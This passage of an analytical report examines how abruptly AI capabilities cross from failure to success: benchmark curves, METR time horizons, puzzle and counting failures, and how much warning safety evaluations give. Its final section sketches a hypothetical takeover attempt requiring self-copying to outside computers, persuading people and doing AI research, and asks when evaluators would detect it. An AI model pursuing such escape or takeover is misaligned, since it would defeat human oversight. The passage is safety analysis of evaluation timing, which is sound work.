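The boundaries stayed stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, but the one for MATH Level 5 kept rising. In one comparison with newly tested models, that boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end. A rise there makes the later curve steeper, and someone who saw only the two curves might wrongly conclude that scale had sharpened the transition.

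Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model as a function of parameter count, which gives widths in this report's default unit. The model assumes that the log-odds of the 98th-percentile score rise linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, with a slope that can change over time.

| Benchmark | Slope, latest models | Boundary at 13 billion parameters | Implied threshold | Implied width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
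| MATH Level 5 | 0.76 | 94% | 0.35 billion | 2.5 decades |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 0.47 | 52% | 11 billion | 4.1 decades |

The last two columns assume natural logarithms, because the paper writes log₁₀ for compute but only log for parameters. Base-10 logarithms would put the MATH threshold at about 3 million parameters, which is too small to be credible for competition mathematics. The model doesn't account for guessing, so the width for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, is probably too large.

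For the earliest models, the slopes were only 0.25 on MATH and zero on MMLU-Pro, so size made no difference to the MMLU-Pro boundary. On MATH, the transition has since narrowed to about a third of its earlier width. Over the same period, the boundary at 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94%, so smaller models now succeed. Under Reading A, transitions should be narrower where thresholds are larger, but here the narrower transition goes with the smaller threshold.

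### Do larger thresholds go with narrower transitions?

None of these fits comes with a correlation between threshold and width, but the eight tasks in the first table allow a rough estimate. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tasks, is +0.36 in Llama-2-equivalent compute. Tasks with larger thresholds therefore tend to have wider transitions in this sample, the opposite of reading A, but with only eight tasks the correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance.

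Much of the correlation comes from three-digit subtraction, which has both the smallest threshold and the narrowest transition. The correlation is +0.04 without that task. It is +0.60 with all eight tasks and actual compute on the axis.

The fitting method could produce a positive correlation by itself, because many of the fits rely on models well below the threshold. Suppose the weaker models score 5% at some level of compute, and the fitted curve must pass through that point. For a logistic curve with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the distance from there to the threshold is

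$$x_0 - x_{5\%} = \frac{\ln 19}{k} = 0.67\,w$$

If the fitted width is 2 decades, the estimated threshold is 1.3 decades away. If noise in the scores raises the fitted width to 3 decades, the estimated threshold moves to 2 decades away. An error in the slope therefore makes the width and the distance to the threshold both too large or both too small, which could hide real sharpening.

Ho and colleagues think the newest benchmarks they study look harder than they are. These benchmarks have few high scores, so most of the data lie on the flat early part of the curve.

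Even so, the widths are hard to reconcile with strong sharpening. In a straight-line fit of log width against log threshold, excluding three-digit subtraction, width increases by about 5% for each tenfold increase in threshold, with a 95% range from a 25% decrease to a 47% increase. Cover's perceptron result would require a 68% decrease. The range ignores the bias from fitting the tail, so it isn't a firm limit, but the data are much easier to reconcile with a mild narrowing than with one as strong as the perceptron's.

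The comparison also doesn't show how much of a benchmark's transition width comes from the transitions on individual questions and how much comes from the spread in their difficulty. BBH, which combines very different tasks, has the widest transition in the table, while three-digit subtraction, which consists of similar problems, has the narrowest. Under the variance rule for benchmark curves, this difference could arise even if every question had a transition of the same width.

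A larger test is possible because the model of Ho and colleagues assigns a difficulty and a slope to each of 38 benchmarks. If Reading A is right, harder benchmarks should have steeper slopes. The test would need to correct for guessing and exclude benchmarks on which no model has got past the midpoint.

### A claim about what controls sharpness

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, listed for NeurIPS 2025, makes the most direct claim about sharpness. Its abstract reports experiments on 12 capabilities in which an S-curve held in 47 of 48 comparisons. It attributes the threshold to the complexity of the data (R² = 0.89) and the sharpness to training dynamics (R² = 0.76).

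If that is right, it is evidence that reading A is not a general law, because threshold and sharpness would depend on different things. Two tasks could have the same threshold but very different widths, depending on how developers trained the models. Reading A could still hold if training dynamics changed systematically as models grew.

The abstract alone is weak evidence for this. It doesn't give the model sizes, a unit for sharpness (such as decades of parameters), or the features of training that predict sharpness. If the R² of 0.76 comes from a single predictor and one data point per capability, its 95% range is about 0.36 to 0.93. With several predictors and only 12 data points, a fairly high R² could arise by chance.

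The result of 47 out of 48 supports the S shape, which Ruan and Zhang and colleagues also found, but it doesn't show how the width varies. The abstract also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one, with 94% of the variance explained. If the researchers first rescaled each curve by its own threshold and sharpness, any set of logistic curves would collapse, however much their widths differed. A collapse after only shifting the curves would be much more informative, because it would mean their widths were the same.

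## Do stronger models fail more abruptly as tasks get longer or harder?

Developers no longer publish the parameter counts of most leading models, so results from these models can't test reading A, but they can test a version of reading B. In this version, task length or difficulty is the control variable, and a model's overall strength is a rough substitute for its size. Stronger models can complete much longer software tasks, but their success rates don't drop over a narrower range of task lengths. Both weak and strong models fail very abruptly on repetitive tasks such as counting.

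### METR's curves

The best data on task length come from METR, a research non-profit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. To measure this, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails.

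For each model, METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length t:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the slope. The curve reaches 80% where (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is

$$R = 4^{1/\beta}$$

The width follows from the exponent, as for any logistic curve written with a power. In decades of task length, it is

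$$w = \frac{\log_{10} 81}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.91}{\beta} \approx 3.17\,\log_{10} R$$

The ratio of the two horizons, R, therefore measures the width regardless of how long the horizons are. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is an hour, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, and the transition runs from about 7 minutes to 9 hours, or 1.9 decades. Halving the width reduces R to its square root, so a ratio of 5.6 would fall to 2.4.

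METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. That corresponds to widths of 1.9 to 2.5 decades.

### What ratio should we expect?

The simplest prediction comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute that the task would take a human. A long task contains more steps, and each step could end the attempt. Success then halves with every additional h minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

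$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This equals 80% at t = 0.32h, so R is 3.1. The curve is the same exponential as in all-or-nothing scoring, with task length on the horizontal axis, so its width is 1.34 decades for every model. A stronger model has a longer half-life, which shifts the curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

Jacob Hilton suggests an alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task is more likely to contain one very hard part, and Hilton assumes that this part decides the outcome. Suppose the task draws n_T random numbers, in proportion to its length, and the model draws n_M from the same distribution. The model succeeds if it holds the highest number. Any of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

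$$p = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

This is METR's curve with β equal to 1, so R is 4 and the width is 1.91 decades, again for every model. Hilton acknowledges that both accounts are incomplete, since a constant failure rate leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors and the hardest-part model leaves out failures on easier parts. Ord replied that it is more natural to picture a series of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must pass.

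In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted new fits of the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which gives a constant failure rate when κ is 1. The fitted κ was below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6.

| Account of failure | R | Width in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 | 1.3 decades |
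| Hardest part decides | 4.0 | 1.9 decades |
| Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 decades |

Under the Weibull curve, reading B would require κ to rise as models improve. Ord reports that κ changed little over the years and that nearly all the improvement came from λ, which sets the curve's position.

### The measured ratios

Hilton also published METR's fitted slopes for 14 models on the original suite of 170 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives slopes for newer models, from METR's public data on the current suite. Zhao used only tasks that a model had attempted at least twice, so these values differ somewhat from METR's. The table converts some of the slopes from both sets.

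| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | R | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | old | 2 seconds | 7.1 | 2.7 decades |
| GPT-3.5 | old | 36 seconds | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | old | 5 minutes | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| o1 | old | 39 minutes | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | old | 1 hour | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| o3 | new | 3.1 hours | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | new | 4.0 hours | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | new | 4.9 hours | 5.7 | 2.4 |
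| GPT-5.3-Codex | new | 7.8 hours | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 11 hours | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | new | 17 hours | 8.0 | 2.9 |

The 50% horizon rose about 1,500-fold from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a consistent change in width. Across the 14 models on the old suite, the rank correlation between horizon and R is only +0.13. Among the ten leading models that Zhao lists on the new suite, it is about +0.85, so models with longer horizons tend to have wider transitions. Under Reading B, both correlations would be negative. Even a slight narrowing with each doubling of model strength should have accumulated over such a large range of horizons, but no model in either list has a ratio below 3.4.

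Individual ratios are unreliable, however. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite gave a ratio of nearly 11, while Zhao's fit to data from the same suite gives 4.0. Their estimates of the 50% horizon also differ, at 289 minutes for METR and 132 for Zhao. The same model puzzled Ord because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average, even though its κ was similar to that of other models.

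The newest models are even harder to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. If we know only that a model's 50% horizon exceeds some value, dividing that value by the 80% horizon gives only a lower limit on R.

### Are the slopes getting flatter?

Some critics think METR's horizons understate progress, because human success also falls as tasks get longer. They would instead use the task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one. Write each curve's log-odds as a − b log₂ t, with t in minutes. The curves then cross at

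$$\log_2 t = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}}$$

In Hilton's table, the human slope b is 0.39 per doubling of task length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 0.70. With intercepts of 2.55 and 4.13, their curves cross at 34 minutes. If a model's slope falls to the human level while its intercept stays higher, the crossing point goes to infinity. METR's early fit for Claude Opus 4.5 had almost exactly the human slope, which put the crossing at hundreds of billions of minutes.

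A forecast based on this measure assumes that slopes are getting flatter, which would mean that stronger models fail less abruptly. But the flatter slopes may result from how the curves were fitted. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR explained that its fits had penalized steep slopes until that month. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR also found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the model achieves 90%, the whole curve flattens to fit those failures. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The effect is largest for the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

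Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the ratio depends on these choices. METR gives enough figures to calculate it in four ways.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours | under 4.5 |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 6.0 |
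| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 5.2 |

The second row is hypothetical, since the model did fail some short tasks. It shows that a few surprising failures account for most of the difference between Opus 4.6 and earlier models. These failures are real and matter to anyone who needs a reliable agent, but they suggest a small remaining failure rate on easy tasks rather than a more gradual decline on hard ones. Rescaling the curve to a ceiling below 100%, as with benchmark scores, would separate the failure rate on easy tasks from the decline on hard ones.

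Noise in task lengths widens the curve in the same way as a spread of difficulty does. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths its experts assign are within a factor of four of the true length. When METR introduced the current suite in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The correction in the third row extrapolates from simulations with extra noise, and METR considers it very uncertain.

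The fit with one shared slope is the most relevant to reading B because it assumes that the transition has the same width for every model. METR tested each method by leaving out a family of similar tasks and predicting a model's results on them. The shared slope gave the best predictions, so estimating a slope for each model added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this with 26 AI models, finding that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The slopes may still differ between models, but by too little for the present data to measure well.

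Nguyen and Fithian also found a reason slopes could appear to differ. They replaced log task length with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost in proportion to log time elsewhere. A model whose horizon lies in the flat region, such as GPT-4o, will seem to have a wide transition in task length even if its transition in difficulty is no wider than other models'. Such a difference belongs under reading C.

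In a Bayesian re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss finds that four forms of growth in ability over time, from steady to accelerating to levelling off, fit the data about equally well. The analysis gives each task its own difficulty and slope, but gives each AI model only an ability. It therefore assumes that reading B is false and doesn't test it.

Moss's results also show how uncertain the 80% horizon is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 21 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length but 0.8 minutes on a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, since it fits all tasks of a given length together. A statistician who works with METR used the second definition in another Bayesian model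 and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, partly because that model treated tasks without human times separately. The choice of analysis can therefore change R by more than any difference in R between GPT-4 and the latest models.

METR's figures for other fields don't settle the question either. Many benchmarks in its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. METR assumed its average slope of 0.6 per doubling for these, which makes all their ratios about 5.

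### The spread of difficulty behind a horizon curve

A horizon curve averages over many tasks, so its width includes the spread in their difficulty. GPT-5's horizon on METR's old suite was a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate near 50% at that length mostly reflects which tasks are in the suite.

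Zhao shows that a single curve can't separate the spread between tasks from the way success falls as any one task gets longer. Repeated runs can, under some assumptions. Suppose a task of length t and difficulty Z has a success rate of

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^m}$$

where s is a constant and m sets how steeply success falls. Two independent runs both succeed with probability p², which doubles the exponent. That has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/m) times longer. After averaging over tasks, the curve for two successes is therefore the curve for one success, moved by 1/m doublings of task length. If m is 1, two runs both succeed half the time at half the usual 50% horizon. If every task were always solved or never solved, the two curves would coincide.

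For the ten leading models on the new suite, Zhao's estimates of 1/m range from 0.36 to 0.74, with a median of 0.52. The width for a task of fixed difficulty is 1.34/m, so the median width is about 0.7 decades, compared with two to three decades for the whole horizon curve. Most of the curve's width would then come from the spread in task difficulty, as it did in the worked example for benchmarks.

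Real sharpening might be hidden at this level. Across all the models Zhao analysed, estimates of 1/m tend to fall as horizons get longer, as reading B predicts. Zhao doesn't interpret the trend, because it could result from where the tasks lie relative to each model's horizon. The ten leading models show no clear differences, since 0.53 lies inside all ten 95% intervals.

The estimates also depend on the source of the task lengths. Nine of the ten intervals for 1/m lie entirely below 1 when all tasks are included, but none does when the analysis is limited to tasks that humans completed under timed conditions. METR also did not test the same task at several lengths, so interpreting m as an effect of length requires an assumption. Testing that assumption would require running shorter and longer versions of the same task many times each.

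### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Puzzles offer this kind of control because researchers can enlarge them step by step. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, solved small versions but fell to zero accuracy on larger ones.

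*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a published reply by Lawsen, argues that some of these failures came from the test. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 15 discs, that is 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limits. Lawsen reported that models did well at this size when asked for a short program that generates the moves. The river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, so no model could have passed them.

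Both objections matter for width because they involve drops in success that don't measure how abruptly a model's reasoning fails. A fixed output limit cuts success to zero at the same puzzle size for every model that would otherwise get that far, and the fall can happen from one puzzle size to the next. Counting impossible puzzles as failures has the same effect.

How abrupt the failure looks also depends on the axis. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, adding 0.3 decades to the solution length. If a model had a constant chance of error on each move, its success rate would fall from 90% to 10% as the number of moves grew 21.9-fold, which takes about 4.5 extra discs. Plotted against the number of discs, this decline would look like a sudden collapse, even though it follows the curve for Ord's constant failure rate.

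*Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) introduces a measure of logical complexity and finds a similar collapse in logic problems, with accuracy dropping sharply once complexity passes a critical level. The sharpness again depends on how the measure spaces the problems, because a measure that rises slowly in the critical region makes any drop look steeper. Training on problems of gradually increasing complexity made the collapse less severe, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how a model fails.

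### Repetition and counting

In repetitive tasks, every step is the same, so difficulty hardly varies. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat one operation N times, such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the negative logarithm of the success rate would grow in proportion to N. It grew faster for every model and task, and accuracy collapsed around a characteristic length.

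*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible cause of abrupt failure. Models became less accurate per step as tasks got longer, even when the researchers gave them the plan and the knowledge they needed. Larger models completed many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Larger models therefore fail at longer task lengths, but that alone doesn't make the transition narrower. If a stronger model's per-step accuracy fell less as the task went on, its success curve would be closer to a simple exponential, and therefore wider.

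The most abrupt failures appear in Dai and Fan (2026), *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They showed 205 models a row of identical items and asked exactly how many there were, testing each length once, from shortest to longest. A model's counting capacity is the length at which its answers stop being mostly correct. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the tests could go up to 3,000.

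Accuracy stayed near 100%, then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth of the capacity. For a capacity of 50, that range is roughly 47 to 53 items. If the fall is logistic, its full width is about 0.07 decades. A constant chance of error per item would make it nearly twenty times wider. METR's curves are at least 24 times wider than the observed fall, partly because METR's tasks vary so much in difficulty.

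Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six models with public weights. Beyond the capacity, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true number of items, but by the last layer the signal fell as the number rose. The models still held some information about the count but could no longer turn it into the right answer.

The capacity depends on both the model and the format. One leading model could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Turning on reasoning did not change the median capacity across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models, though it used about 224 times as many output tokens.

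Dai and Fan divided each model's lengths by its own capacity to compare the shapes of the curves. This shifts the curves without changing their widths. All 294 fitted records had the same general shape, though capacities spanned two orders of magnitude. The match is loose, since the drop covered 5% to 43% of capacity in ten models they tested repeatedly. They don't report how this percentage varies with capacity or parameter count.

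If the typical transition width of a tenth of capacity holds for every model, a model that can count to 50 fails over about 5 items and one that can count to 500 fails over about 50. The stronger model then fails more gradually when measured in items, but just as abruptly on a logarithmic scale.

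## How much warning does a transition of a given width give?

A width in decades of compute becomes a length of time once we know how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 decades a year. For a transition w decades wide and growth of g decades a year, the crossing takes

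$$t = \frac{w}{g} \text{ years}$$

The transition for three-digit subtraction, which has a fitted width of 0.8 decades, would take about 14 months. The transition for GPQA Diamond, which is roughly 5 decades wide, would take about seven years.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, so the first figure could be from 12 to 16 months and the second from 6.4 to 8.3 years. The longer projection also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and an increase of 5 decades (a factor of 100,000) would take nine years.

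### Why the real warning is shorter

The calculation is for a developer who trains larger models with the same recipe, but developers also improve the recipe. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Multiplying this sixfold gain by the yearly growth in training compute gives a thirtyfold yearly increase in effective compute (actual compute adjusted for better training), or 1.48 decades.

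| Width | Time from compute growth alone | Time with better training as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 decades | 14 months | 6.5 months |
| 2.2 decades | 3.1 years | 18 months |
| 5 decades | 7.2 years | 3.4 years |

The estimate of 3.4 years may be too short. The width of 5 orders of magnitude comes from pooling models of different ages, so the calculation probably counts some improvements in training twice.

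Six times a year is also an average, and some improvements come all at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of progress. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A one-off jump like this can move models partway through a transition with hardly any growth in training compute. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

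AI systems that help with research may shorten the time further. The website Globaia reports an October 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

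If effective compute grew by twice as many decades (factors of ten) per year as usual, a transition 0.8 decades wide would take a little over three months. In simulations by Epoch AI, it took two to three months of data to detect a doubling in the pace of progress on its capability scale. Most of a narrow transition could therefore pass before anyone had confirmed that progress was speeding up.

### Two recent benchmark histories

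FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI released it in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. The best score on announcement day was 6.25%, or three problems, according to the Manifold prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%.

| Model | Period | Score | Problem set |
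|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 6% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | Late 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 19% | Original, larger token budget |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First half of 2026 | 38% | Original, larger token budget |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% | Corrected |

The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 Pro score from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The test conditions changed twice. From November 2025, models got ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, a review corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 43 that remain, 41 are private, so a score of 98% means 40 of those 41 answers were right.

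If no model could have earned credit on the 19 faulty problems, the maximum score on the original set was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already covered about 60% of the rise to that maximum. Part of the jump from 38% to 98% would then come from the correction, which raised the maximum score.

Even so, the best score went from below 10% to above 90% within 14 months. Outsiders can't convert this width in time to a width in parameters without knowing the models' sizes. At the usual rate, training compute would have grown by 0.8 decades (factors of ten) over those months. If compute alone had produced the rise, Tier 4's transition would be as narrow as that of three-digit subtraction, which is hard to believe for a varied set of research problems. Counting better training as well gives a width of 1.7 decades, which is closer to the widths of other benchmarks.

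Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.5% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives a score of 62.7% in September 2026. Both figures come from the standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. No model has passed 90% with this harness, so the transition's full width in time is still unknown.

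The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that harness, the model got nearly everything right.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
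| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All eight scores come from one set of weights, so changing the settings covered most of the transition without changing the model's size. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a smaller gain of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tests a model in one set-up can therefore badly underestimate what it will do in another, and anyone who learns of the better set-up late gets less warning.

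The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol against 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, mixes the two harnesses. On the standard harness, OpenAI's flagship still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in one step.

### How far apart are the tests?

The warning a developer gets also depends on how often it tests. Let Δ be the distance between successive tested models, in decades of effective compute. On average, w/Δ tested models land inside a transition of width w. If Δ is larger than w, at most one does, and the chance that none does is 1 − w/Δ. For example, if tests are 1.6 decades apart, half of all transitions 0.8 decades wide would fall entirely between two tests, with one model scoring below 10% and the next above 90%.

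Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version in force from July 2026 commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months. It also requires extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses help when progress is uneven, but they start only once the more capable model exists, which is too late for a warning if that model has already crossed the whole transition.

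Earlier versions of the policy gave more detail on the spacing of tests. The 2023 version set a three-month interval between them. Anthropic missed it by three days in one round, and in October 2024 extended it to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The 2024 version also made a more than fourfold increase in effective compute a reason for a new comprehensive assessment. Fourfold is 0.6 decades, and six months at thirtyfold yearly growth is 0.74 decades. Either interval would put at least one test inside a transition 0.8 decades wide. If progress were twice as fast, six months would cover about 1.5 decades, and nearly half of such transitions would fall between tests.

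The 2023 policy also included a safety buffer, under which tests should raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Whether any test can do that depends on the width of the transition. If the dangerous level is the threshold, halfway up a logistic curve, a model with a sixth of the necessary effective compute is 0.78 decades short of it.

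| Width | Share of the rise completed at one-sixth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 5 decades | 34% |
| 2.2 decades | 17% |
| 0.8 decades | 1.4% |

Early signs are easy to see when the transition is 2.2 decades wide, but if it is 0.8 decades wide, a model answering 100 questions, with no credit for guessing, would get all of them wrong about a quarter of the time. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. This position is sensible as long as the relevant transitions stay wide.

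A warning at the halfway point of the transition may come too late for some dangers. If an attacker can fail without consequence, a 10% success rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. A useful warning then has to come earlier, when success rates are so low that small tests show few or no successes.

Other developers face the same problem. OpenAI has built automated evaluations so that it can test more often. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind (2025) commits to applying safeguards before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, which it can do only if its early-warning tests detect that a model is approaching that level.

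Frequent releases should give more warning, since each one is a chance to test. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on its capability index. But releases are not evenly spaced in capability, as OpenAI's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain Claude Mythos's jump. A jump like that can take models from failure to success in a single release, even when the transition is wide enough that releases at the average spacing would have shown it partway through.

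### When a danger needs several capabilities

Some people expect dangerous AI to arrive suddenly even if every skill improves gradually. A takeover attempt, for example, might require a system to copy itself to outside computers, persuade people to help it and do its own AI research. If it lacks any of these skills, the attempt fails. So the danger could stay near zero while each skill improves, and then appear when the last one is good enough.

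The arithmetic seems to support this. If the attempt needs five independent skills, all five must work, just as every token must be right in a five-token answer under all-or-nothing scoring. Success therefore stays rare until each skill is fairly reliable.

On an axis of log compute, however, combining skills narrows the transition only a little. If each skill follows the same logistic curve with slope k, the chance of managing all five reaches 10% when each skill is at 63%, and 90% when each is at 97.9%. From the log-odds at those two points, the width is

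$$w_5 = \frac{3.85 - 0.54}{k} \approx \frac{3.3}{k}$$

A single skill has a width of 4.4/k, so the combination is 25% narrower. If each skill's transition is 2.2 decades wide and effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the combined transition takes 13 months instead of 18. Adding more skills never makes it more than about 30% narrower than a single skill's transition. If each skill instead follows the all-or-nothing curve with the same exponent, the width doesn't change, because extra skills act like extra steps in one task.

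The bigger effect is on when the warning starts. In this example, tests of the separate skills reach 10% about 11 months before a test of the whole task does, so an evaluator who runs only the whole-task test gets about 11 months less warning.

The best objection to this argument is that different skills are unlikely to become reliable at the same time, and the danger can't arrive before the slowest of them. Evaluators can test each skill separately, study the ones that arrive early and watch for the one that is still missing. If four of the five skills are already reliable, the combined curve follows the fifth, so the danger arrives no more suddenly than that skill does.

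The objection works only if the evaluators know which skill is missing and can test it. If nobody thought to track the last skill the task needs, it could appear without warning. If AI research ability matures before the other skills, the system could also help improve the skills it still lacks, and their transitions would then take less time than past growth rates suggest. Even a long delay before the last skill appears has a drawback, because the other skills keep improving in the meantime, and the first system able to attempt the whole task would already be very good at most of it.
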